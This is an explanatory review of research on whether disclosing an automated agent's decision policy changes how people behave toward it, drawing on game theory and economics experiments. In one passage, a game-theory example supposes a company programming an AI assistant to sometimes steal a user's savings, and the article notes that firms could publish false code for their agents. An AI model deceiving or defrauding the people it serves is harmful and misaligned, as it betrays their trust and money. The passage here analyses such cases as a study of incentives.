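# Does disclosing an AI agent's policy change how people act toward it?

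## What disclosing a policy means and how its effect is measured

An automated agent's policy, or decision rule, is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Policy disclosure means telling the people who interact with the agent all or part of that rule. Most of the evidence on whether disclosure changes their behaviour comes from experimental economics, where researchers have paired people with computer opponents for more than fifty years. The question now matters in practice because firms let software set prices, place bids and negotiate with people who often know little about it.

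The effect of disclosing an agent's policy depends on the policy, because disclosure can lead people to take advantage of the agent, give way to it or cooperate with it. Suppose a retailer's software purchasing agent buys cardboard boxes from a supplier, who makes them for €7 each. Under one policy, the agent opens at €8, adds 20 cents each time the supplier refuses, and stops at €10. A supplier who hasn't read this policy may settle at €9 for fear that another refusal will end the talks, while one who has read it can refuse ten times and sell at €10. Under a second policy, the agent offers €8.50 once and buys elsewhere if the supplier refuses. An informed supplier accepts at once, whereas an uninformed one might haggle and lose the sale. Under a third, the agent pays €9 until the first late delivery and €8 from then on, which gives a supplier who knows the policy a reason to be punctual.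 An average effect of disclosure across all policies would therefore mean very little.

In this example, the agent serves the retailer, and the supplier is the agent's counterpart, the person on the other side of the interaction.

### Four grades of disclosure

At a minimum, the retailer can reveal that the supplier is dealing with a machine. This is identity disclosure, and it tells the supplier nothing about the agent's rule. The retailer can also state the agent's aim, such as buying as cheaply as possible. An aim narrows the range of likely rules but doesn't identify one. The agent that climbs to €10 and the agent that makes a single offer could both have this aim, yet the supplier should reply to them in opposite ways. Disclosing part of the rule is more informative still. For example, the retailer might reveal that the agent raises its offer after a refusal but keep the ceiling secret.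 A supplier that knows the whole rule can work out the agent's next move in any situation.

A description of an AI agent's aim can leave out useful parts of the rule it follows. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had people bid for a prize against another person or an AI agent, in an auction where both sides pay their final bids and only the higher bidder wins. Some participants read that their opponent was or might be an "AI trained to play optimally". This accurately described the trained agents' aim, but it didn't mention that they never conceded when they were only one bidding step behind. A participant could therefore win a round against them only by raising again while already ahead. For someone trying to earn money in that auction, knowing this part of the rule would have been more useful than knowing the aim.

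Disclosing a whole rule also requires a rule that people can understand. Ferraz and Houf's agents were neural networks, and a printout of their parameters would have disclosed the full policy without helping anyone understand it. Even with simpler programs, experimenters have resorted to tables, figures and interactive tools to explain a strategy.

### Two games and some terms

Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The points below come from *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026). Each cell lists player 1's points first.

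| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| Player 1 defects | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given policy. If the game lasts one round, defecting is the best response to any policy because it earns 120 instead of 75 against a cooperator, and 30 instead of 15 against a defector. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The one-round game has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect and earn 30 each, although both would have earned 75 by cooperating.

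When the game is repeated, cooperation can earn more than defection. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed probability δ of another, and that player 2 is a computer running Grim trigger. This policy cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates gets 75 points a round, for an expected total of 75/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 120 in the first round and 30 in each later one, for an expected total of 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). The totals are equal at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.75, cooperation yields 300 points and defection 210; at δ = 0.25, cooperation yields 100 and defection 130. So a player who knows the policy and cares only about expected points should always cooperate when δ is above 0.5 and always defect when it is below.

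The same player can't make this calculation against another person. When δ is high enough, the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and the payoffs don't show which one the other person has in mind. This uncertainty about what the other party will do, called strategic uncertainty, can stop people from cooperating even when they would gain from it. Duffy and colleagues told their participants that they faced a computer, that it played Grim trigger, and exactly what this meant. They say this design removes the multiplicity of equilibria, minimizes strategic uncertainty and leaves little room for altruism, which turns a two-player game into a one-person decision problem. The first two changes follow from a fixed rule that the participant knows. Altruism drops out mainly because the opponent is a machine, and would presumably do so even if the participant knew nothing about the rule.

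In the ultimatum game, which is often used in bargaining research, a proposer offers a responder a share of, say, €10, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts €1, since the alternative is zero, and a proposer who expects this offers €1. If the responder is instead an AI agent that rejects anything below €4, a proposer who knows the rule offers €4 and keeps €6. A proposer who doesn't know the rule has to guess, and might offer €3 and get nothing, or offer €5 and give away €1 more than necessary. Disclosure matters much less when the roles are reversed. If the agent makes the offer and the game ends after the person answers, the person sees the offer before deciding, so knowing the rule behind it doesn't change what they can earn. Knowing an agent's policy can increase what a person earns only when the person has to act before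 seeing the agent's move, or when the agent will react later.

### Three comparisons

Researchers have used three kinds of comparison to study how people act toward computers, and only one tests disclosure directly.

The most common design, which could be called the opponent comparison, has one group play against people and another against a computer whose rule the experimenter has fully described. If the groups behave differently, the cause may be that the opponent is a machine, that the participants know its rule, or that the machine plays differently from a person. This problem arises in experiments with public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. People contribute about half as much when the other players are computers, and researchers have mostly interpreted the drop as a measure of social motives. But Houser and Kurzban,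 whose 2002 experiment began this line of work, also told participants in every round what the computers were about to contribute. This turned a game of simultaneous choices into one in which the participant moved last, knowing what the others would contribute, so comparison with the all-human groups cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the machine.

The disclosure comparison holds the agent fixed and varies what people know about it. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) did this at the level of mere existence. They ran markets with six human traders each, in three versions: without a software trader, with one that nobody mentioned, and with the same one publicly announced. The difference between announced and unannounced is the effect of the disclosure, and the difference between unannounced and absent is the effect of the program's own trading. Ferraz and Houf varied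 the description and the opponent together, with 1,395 participants, and estimated

Y = α + β·Actual + γ·Info + ε,

where Y is a pair's average closing price, Actual records whom the participant really faced, and Info records which opponents the participant had read were possible. The coefficients in γ give the effect of a description with the opponent held constant. Some of the descriptions did move prices by themselves. One weakness is that whole sessions, and not individual participants, received a treatment, so that some other difference between sessions could in principle be at work.

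Repeated play can complicate even a clean comparison between informed and uninformed players. People who play many rounds against an undisclosed policy may work it out. If they do, the gap between the two groups should shrink as play goes on, and an average over all rounds will understate the effect of disclosure at a first meeting. The agent's policy also has to stay the same. If the agent learns from its opponents, informed people will train it differently from uninformed ones, and the two groups will eventually face different agents.

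In an announcement comparison, researchers tell participants that an algorithm is present when it is not. Any change in behaviour is an announcement effect, which expectation alone must have produced. This would be the neatest way to isolate what people believe about machines, but economists almost never run it because experimental economics enforces a rule against lying to participants, as Grossklags and Schmidt explain in a footnote. Researchers usually get around the rule by telling participants, truthfully, that an algorithm might be present. In Ferraz and Houf's experiment, 27 pairs of people read that they had an even chance of facing a human or an optimising AI, and then faced each other. Farjam and Kirchkamp left some all-human groups in an asset market unsure whether algorithms were trading. Such designs measure the effect of a possible machine, which may well be weaker than the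 effect of a certain one.

### What fifty years of computer players measured

*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) is the fullest survey of this research. It covers 90 economic experiments in which people played against or alongside computers, and excludes studies that misled participants about their opponents. People generally behaved more selfishly and more rationally towards computers than towards other people, and often learned to exploit the computers, even when they started with little information.

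This literature appears ideal for studying disclosure. By March's classification, 50 of the 90 studies explained the computer's strategy in full, 20 explained it in part, and 15 revealed only that a computer was there, if each study is counted under the fullest description it gave. One study did not reveal even that, and four could not be classified. March counts as partial both statements of an aim, such as that the computer would "make as much money as possible for itself", and fragments of a rule, such as that its choices were fixed in advance. Of the 90 studies, 54 compared play with computers to play without them.

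Those 54 are opponent comparisons, however, and the detailed descriptions served another purpose. Most of the experimenters used computers for experimental control. In 31 studies the main aim was to reduce noise. For example, an economist studying how sellers set prices would replace the buyers with programs that bought at any price below their valuation, so that erratic buyers could not distort the results. Another 18 studies used computers to remove strategic uncertainty, and all but one of these described the program fully, because the method does not work otherwise. In designs like these, every participant who meets the computer gets the same description, so the effect of disclosure cannot be measured.

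March's overview lists only four of the 90 studies as having more than one level of information. In two, the information seems to have changed together with the computer's strategy. The third, an ultimatum game experiment by Winter and Zamir, revealed the computers' presence to some participants and concealed it from others, with little difference in behaviour, but it did not vary whether participants were told the rule the computers followed. The fourth, an auction experiment, explained the robots' strategies to some participants but not to others.

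Comparing studies with full disclosure to studies with little would not solve the problem, because the amount of information varies with the type of program. Experimenters fully described the computer's strategy in 37 of the 46 treatments where it followed an equilibrium strategy, but they seldom explained adaptive algorithms in any detail, partly because these are hard to explain. A difference between the two sets of studies would therefore reflect the policies at least as much as the disclosure. The learning systems that firms might actually deploy are also mostly in the studies with little disclosure.

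### When people copy what they read

March also warns that people who read a description of the computer's strategy may imitate it because they take it for expert advice on how to play. The disclosure then changes their behaviour, but not because they are responding to the opponent. This can happen even in a well-designed disclosure comparison.

Chen and Takeuchi (2008) designed the auction experiment mentioned above, reported in *Multi-Object Auctions with Package Bidding*, to detect this. In it, 120 participants each competed with two robots for four items and could bid on any combination of them. Another 60 bid only against other people. A "sincere" robot bid the true value of every package in one auction format and followed a comparable best-response rule in the other. A "random" robot based its bids on arbitrary amounts between zero and 120% of the true values. All 120 participants who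 faced robots knew they were doing so, and half of them also read a description of how the robots bid.

The first format was a Vickrey auction, in which a winner's payment depends on the other bids. Bidding one's true value on every package is best whatever the others do, so knowing the robots' rule gives a bidder no strategic reason to bid differently. Yet participants who had read about at least one sincere robot were 16.4 percentage points more likely to bid on a given package than the other participants who faced robots. In the second format, an ascending auction, the description led to more best-response bids when both robots were sincere. Nobody seems to have copied the random robot. Chen and Takeuchi conclude that participants learned selectively from the robots, picking up the strategy that looked sensible. Copying made them better bidders here, but a reader who saw only the rise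 in rational play could easily have mistaken it for a response to a predictable opponent.

March suggests giving the computer a different role from the participant's, or describing what it does without explaining its reasoning. The structure of the game can also help. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, someone who copies Grim trigger cooperates in the first round at every δ, whereas someone who best-responds to it defects from the start when δ is below one half. Duffy and colleagues had participants play at values on both sides of that threshold, so first-round choices at low δ can show whether participants were copying or best-responding. This confusion is less likely with the supplier of cardboard boxes, because a seller has little use for a buying rule.

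## What game theory predicts when one side's policy is known

Game theory predicts that people will exploit some disclosed policies, give way to others, and cooperate with still others. The game of chicken can produce all of these outcomes. In this version, a person and an automated agent race towards each other in separate cars, and each has to swerve or go straight. The person's points come first in each cell.

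| | Agent swerves | Agent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the person knows that the agent always swerves, the best response is to go straight, which earns 4 points instead of 3. If the person knows that the agent always goes straight, the best response is to swerve, which earns 1 point instead of 0. An agent with fast enough sensors could also match whatever the person does. Against such an agent, swerving earns the person 3 points and going straight earns 0, so a person who knows the policy swerves and both sides get 3.

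Someone who doesn't know the agent's policy has no obvious choice. The game has one equilibrium in which the person swerves and the agent goes straight, another with the roles reversed, and a third in which each side swerves half the time and averages 2 points. The next table assumes that an uninformed person swerves half the time, as in the third equilibrium, and lists the person's average points followed by the agent's.

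| Agent's policy | Person uninformed | Person informed |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3.5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Always go straight | 0.5, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Match the person | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

Knowing the policy helps the person in every row. It could hardly hurt them, because an informed person facing a fixed policy can still make any choice an uninformed one could.

But the agent's owner chooses the policy, and a disclosure requirement may change that choice. An owner who expects the policy to become public does best with "always go straight", which earns 4 points. The person then gets 1 point, less than the 2 they would expect if neither side knew the other's plan and both swerved half the time. A disclosure requirement could therefore leave people worse off, even though learning the policy helps them when the policy is already fixed.

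### Commitment

"Always go straight" earns 4 only if the person is sure that the agent won't swerve at the last moment. The owner needs commitment, which means that the agent can't depart from its policy and others can see and rely on this. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

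In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to go higher achieves little if the seller knows how much the buyer values it. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

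The bet works only if the seller sees it, understands it and believes it. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet must also be hard to undo, since, as Schelling points out, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Bargaining through an agent is another way to commit, if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. Software can meet both conditions, but a firm that can update its agent overnight has made only a weak commitment.

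Commitment is also dangerous when both sides can make it. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer and seller negotiate by post, and each signs a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. Their commitments are incompatible, so there is no sale. Two agents that always go straight would crash for the same reason.

The matching agent needs commitment just as much. Once the person has swerved, the agent could earn 4 instead of 3 by going straight. Once the person has gone straight, it could earn 1 instead of 0 by swerving. The owner would therefore prefer to break both the policy's promise to swerve if the person swerves and its threat to go straight if the person goes straight.

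Game theorists call a party that commits first a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the party that responds a follower. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the leader's advantage with this game, in which the leader's points come first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
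| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up because it earns more whatever the follower does. The follower anticipates this and plays Left, so both get 1. A leader who can commit to Down gets 2, because the follower's best response is then Right. Announcing Down without committing to it doesn't work, because the follower knows the leader would gain by switching to Up.

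The leader can do better still by committing to a random policy. If it plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. The follower must know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, because a follower who saw that Up had been drawn would play Left. Disclosing the policy of an agent that randomises is therefore different from disclosing its next move.

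von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that leadership is advantageous in a general sense: taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those in the simultaneous game. This holds for a leader who commits to the best available policy. An owner who discloses "always swerve" is a leader too, and gets 1 point.

### When reading the policy is difficult

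These results assume that the follower sees the policy perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes can eliminate the leader's advantage. To see why, suppose the follower in Conitzer's game is certain that the leader has committed to Down, but reports of the leader's choice are occasionally wrong. The follower then dismisses any report of Up as an error and plays Right anyway. This lets the leader play Up and get 3, so the follower had no grounds for certainty.

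This problem affects only policies that the owner would like to abandon. In chicken, an agent has no reason to stop going straight if the person is sure to swerve, so a little noise does no harm. The matching agent is more vulnerable because its owner would prefer it to go straight once the person has swerved.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) argued in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

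The effort of reading a policy causes a similar difficulty. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, commitment becomes worthless if observing the leader's action takes even a little effort or expense. A follower who already feels sure what the leader will do won't bother to check, which again frees the leader to do something else. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational and sometimes choose inferior actions.

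*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out what happens when one party can pay to test the other's software. In the main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Without access to the code, Alice expects theft and declines. The company then shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do.

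In one equilibrium, the company programs the AI to steal with a probability of 7%. Alice pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without testing. Testing saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, or $7,000 on average, which is what the test costs. The company earns $25,000 by being honest and the same on average by stealing, because an AI that steals gets $150,000 in the one case in six when Alice doesn't test. Alice's expected gain is $16,250. Both sides do better than they would without the test, although it is still also an equilibrium for Alice to refuse to deal at all.

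If the test cost $1,000, the probability of theft in this equilibrium would fall to 1%, but Alice wouldn't test more often. Her rate of testing has to be just high enough to deter the company, and the company's incentive hasn't changed. So making a policy easier to read can improve the policy even if no more people read it.

### Conditional cooperation

An agent that can't see the person's move in time to respond in the same round can still respond in a later one, as Grim trigger does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a person facing a known Grim trigger agent earns more on average by cooperating than by defecting when δ, the probability of another round, is above 0.5. This is because defecting gains 45 points now but loses 45 in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), exceeds one only when δ is above 0.5. At δ = 0.7, cooperation earns 250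 points on average and defection earns 190.

A player also cannot gain by cooperating for a while and then defecting. Duffy and colleagues point out that the chance of another round is always the same, so if cooperation is best in the first round, it stays best. After a defection, the agent will never cooperate again, so the player should keep defecting. If the player knew which round was last, they should instead cooperate until that round and defect in it.

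A player who doesn't know the other side's policy needs a higher δ to justify cooperating. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to play Grim trigger or to defect always. With these payoffs, the player does better with Grim trigger than with constant defection only if δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. So at δ = 0.55, learning that the opponent plays Grim trigger should turn a defector into a cooperator. At δ = 0.7 the information matters less, because a one-in-five chance of facing Grim trigger is already enough to justify cooperation. In theory, disclosing this policy makes the most difference when cooperation is only just worthwhile.

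The best response also depends on the exact form of the policy. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, so it resumes cooperating after the other player does. At δ = 0.7, someone who knows this can alternate between defecting and cooperating for an average total of about 256 points, slightly more than the 250 from steady cooperation. The agent's total drops from 250 to about 194. Steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat only when δ exceeds 0.75. An owner who says just that the agent "cooperates as long as you do" could be describing either policy, but a player interested only in points would treat them differently. Experiments would have to test whether real people make such calculations.

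### Exploitability

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent cannot benefit from its opponent knowing its policy. How much it can lose depends on the policy's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent playing its best response can win against that policy than against an optimal one.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores one point and a loss minus one. An agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this should always play paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If the agent instead plays each move a third of the time, every reply averages zero. Its owner can publish that policy without losing anything, provided the random draws stay secret. But the equal mix also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays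 rock.

Some much more complicated policies are also safe to publish. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly optimal strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A program called Cepheus found the strategy by playing against itself. For each decision, it tracked how much better the alternatives would have done and gradually shifted towards the ones that would have done well.

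In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) reported that Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. If an opponent knew the perfect counter-strategy and played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, Cepheus would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing ahead.

A public website let visitors inspect Cepheus's strategy and play against it. Over about two years, they played more than 3.5 million games and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per game. Even the best fifth of the regular players lost an average of 87 thousandths. Probably few of these visitors were experts, and nobody recorded whether they had studied the strategy. The exploitability figure is stronger evidence that Cepheus is safe to publish, because it is calculated for an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly.

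A program can have a good playing record and still be vulnerable to an opponent who knows its strategy. Polaris, an earlier program, narrowly won a match against human players in 2008 and lost only about 22 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus, but a best-responding opponent could have won 235. Hyperborean, a program from 2009, lost even less to Cepheus, but a best-responding opponent could have won 441. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 from a weaker player, so publishing either strategy could have led to heavy losses.

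Cepheus's guarantee covers a two-player game with strictly opposed interests. When both sides could gain by working together, disclosing a policy that contains a secret can prevent them from doing so. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of two people who could start a business and earn 100 each, after which one of them would protect their profits with a password. If the other partner can't predict the password, they won't try to steal the money, because a wrong guess means jail. If they can predict it, theft becomes profitable. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the 100 they could have earned.

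### Policies that read each other

If both sides, not just one, use software whose code the other can read, cooperation is possible even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to choose for them. Each program can read the other before choosing. For example, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

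The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 75. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can earn at most 30. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. As in Grim trigger, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, but here the retaliation happens within a single round.

Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as no player gets less than the others could limit them to. The outcome can be unfair. For example, two programs could have one player always cooperate while the other defects half the time, for averages of 45 and 97.5 points. The first player would accept this because deviating would earn them at most 30. Transparency on both sides therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which deal the players will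 reach.

The identical-text test is also impractical, because a program with one extra space would fail it even if it behaved identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing texts, so that opponents that act alike get the same treatment.

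However, reading code well is hard. In a 2013 tournament of prisoner's dilemma programs, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models may be making it easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

A person has no code to submit, so an agent can't check whether a person who says "I'll cooperate if you do" is telling the truth. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, the agent therefore has to treat trustworthy and untrustworthy people alike. The person earns more by defecting whatever the agent's policy is, so disclosure alone can't produce cooperation between players who care only about points. The agent has to react to what the person does. If it moves second and is known to copy the person's choice, the person earns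 75 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. If it doesn't move second, it needs further rounds in which to react, as Grim trigger does.

In the game of chicken, a player whose policy can't be read is in a weaker bargaining position. The agent's owner can publish "always go straight", while a person who vows to do the same may still swerve. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a subsidy more than covers the cost of reading the agent's policy, the person always reads it and the agent's side becomes the Stackelberg leader.

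But the person can read the agent, not the firm behind it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) models this with a player, Bob, who chooses a robot to deal with Alice. Alice can simulate the robot but not Bob. A firm could also publish false code, or change the code after publishing it, as Kovařík and colleagues warn. The person would then choose the best response to a policy that the agent isn't following.

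## How people treat a partner they know only to be a machine

People who read an agent's policy also learn that the agent is a machine, and that alone can change how they act. In many experiments, people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Experiments that disclose only that the agent is a machine help separate this penalty from the effect of disclosing its policy.

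### One bot under two labels

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. They varied the partner separately from what participants were told about that partner, so some participants received true information and others received false information.

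| | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was a bot | 160 | 188 |

The researchers lied to 340 people, which let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's play. The top row is also a true announcement comparison.

The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the bot and 41% of the time with humans, averaged over both labels. The gap widened during the game because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the bot held steady.

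Identifying the bot as a machine reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points. Participants cooperated more with a bot they took for human than with a real person, but less with an identified bot than with a person they knew to be human. By the end of the game, this second gap had closed, mainly because cooperation between people had fallen.

Labeling the partner a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. From the second round on, people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less, whether their partner had just cooperated or defected. This gap didn't shrink significantly over 50 rounds, even as people gained experience with a cooperative bot.

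Some of the gap in later rounds may come from the bot itself. S++ has an aspiration level, the payoff it needs to keep its current strategy. This level falls when partners defect, and a lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Identified bots met more defection, so their aspiration levels fell further. But this can't explain the gap in the second and third rounds, because the analysis of those rounds accounts for the partner's earlier choices.

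Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to restore cooperation by telling another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. These participants cooperated about as much as those told only that they faced a bot. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But the message didn't mention that the bot rewarded cooperation or punished prolonged defection, so a sceptical participant had little reason to believe it. The message's failure is therefore weak evidence about how explaining the bot's rule would have affected cooperation.

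*Experimental Exploration* (2025), a much smaller study, also found that cooperation varied with the partner's label. Its 30 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with language-model agents presented as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. The sample is too small to establish which kind of machine people cooperate with least.

### Expecting cooperation but not returning it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these motives through nine experiments with 1,975 participants in total. Each participant played a game once with either a person or an AI agent, and knew which. On average, the AI made each choice as often as the human players the researchers had observed.

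One of the games was a trust game. The first player, or truster, can stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or continue. If the truster continues, the second player, or trustee, chooses between 70 points each and 100 for the trustee with nothing for the truster. The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In their stag hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other player does, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns a player 50 points less than cooperating would.

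| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, truster | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, trustee | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. Yet participants cooperated less with the AI in the three situations where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner: as trustees, in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken.

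The strongest evidence comes from the trustees, who chose after learning that their partner had trusted them. They no longer had to predict what their partner would do, yet the share who cooperated fell from 75% with a human partner to 34% with a machine. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and with two-sided tests both differences would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

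In most of these experiments, participants read that their partner was an AI and also that it was being developed to reason like a human. The researchers therefore repeated the trust game and chicken with 636 new participants. Half read nothing about the AI's reasoning, and the other half read that it earned money for the institution it represented. Trustees exploited the AI in both groups. In chicken, people cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

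The last experiment tested whether people would exploit a partner who had clearly been kind. The first player could end the game or pass the decision to the second. The second player could then end the game or hand the final decision back, which risked everything and offered no extra reward. If the decision came back, the first player could split the money evenly or take it all. Of the first players who reached this point, 43% split the money with a human and 22% with an AI.

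People don't always cooperate less with a machine in one-shot games. In a laboratory experiment at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Exploiting the machine*, 2025) found that the partner's identity had no effect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. When the game had a fixed number of rounds, however, participants cooperated less with an artificial agent than with other people. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate, as Karpus and colleagues also found.

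Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' first-round result also suggests that the penalty is small, or absent, when people choose simultaneously and have no history with their partner. Experiments can easily miss a small penalty. If the true difference were seven percentage points, for example, an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

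When people exploit a deployed agent, the person or firm it works for usually bears the loss. Exploiting it may still seem harmless because a machine has no use for money. In the experiment at the Universitat Jaume I, participants exploited an artificial agent more than they exploited human partners, even though it acted on behalf of a human.

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five kinds of game in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the earnings. In some treatments ChatGPT took over at random, and in others the player could choose to delegate to it. The other player usually made two decisions in each game, one to apply if a human was deciding and one to apply if ChatGPT was.

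Participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56% of the time with a human and 49% of the time with ChatGPT. In the stag hunt, they cooperated 76% of the time with a human and 70% with ChatGPT. In the trust game, 74% of trusters trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. Trustees returned an average of 2.55 out of 6 units to a human and 2.35 when ChatGPT had decided to trust them.

All these differences are statistically significant, but the difference for trustees is much smaller than in the experiments of Karpus and colleagues. People may exploit a machine less when a human stands to lose, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and neither compared the same agent with and without a human beneficiary. Asking people to make both decisions side by side may also have encouraged them to treat the two cases differently.

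Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier version of the same study, estimated that the reaction to ChatGPT reduced average payoffs by 6%, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in an ultimatum game. They calculated this by pairing participants who had each made their choices for a game with ChatGPT. The estimates therefore apply to two people who each think the other is ChatGPT, not to a person playing with ChatGPT, which always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Petrova's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, a press article from March 2026, covers the same experiment and adds no new data.

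The penalty disappeared when participants didn't know who was deciding. In some treatments players could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, and they did so 41% of the time. Their partners generally expected this, yet treated the unknown decision-maker much as they treated a human. They cooperated somewhat more than they would have if they had averaged their behaviour towards people and towards ChatGPT.

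### Where the penalty shrinks

The drop in cooperation with machines varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the American participants from the 2021 study. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Among Japanese trustees in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

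The researchers predicted that Japanese participants would exploit the AI more than they exploited humans, but couldn't confirm this. There may still be a modest penalty in Japan, since the trustees' ten-point difference could be real. But any penalty among Japanese trustees was clearly smaller than among American trustees, whose cooperation fell by 41 points. The study reused the earlier American data, so it adds evidence about Japan but doesn't replicate the American result.

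Communication can also narrow the gap. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), participants could make promises before playing a prisoner's dilemma. When their partner proposed cooperation and kept its word over repeated trials, about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and then cooperated, whether the partner was human or AI. A kept promise gives people some evidence about the partner's policy, even if nobody has disclosed it.

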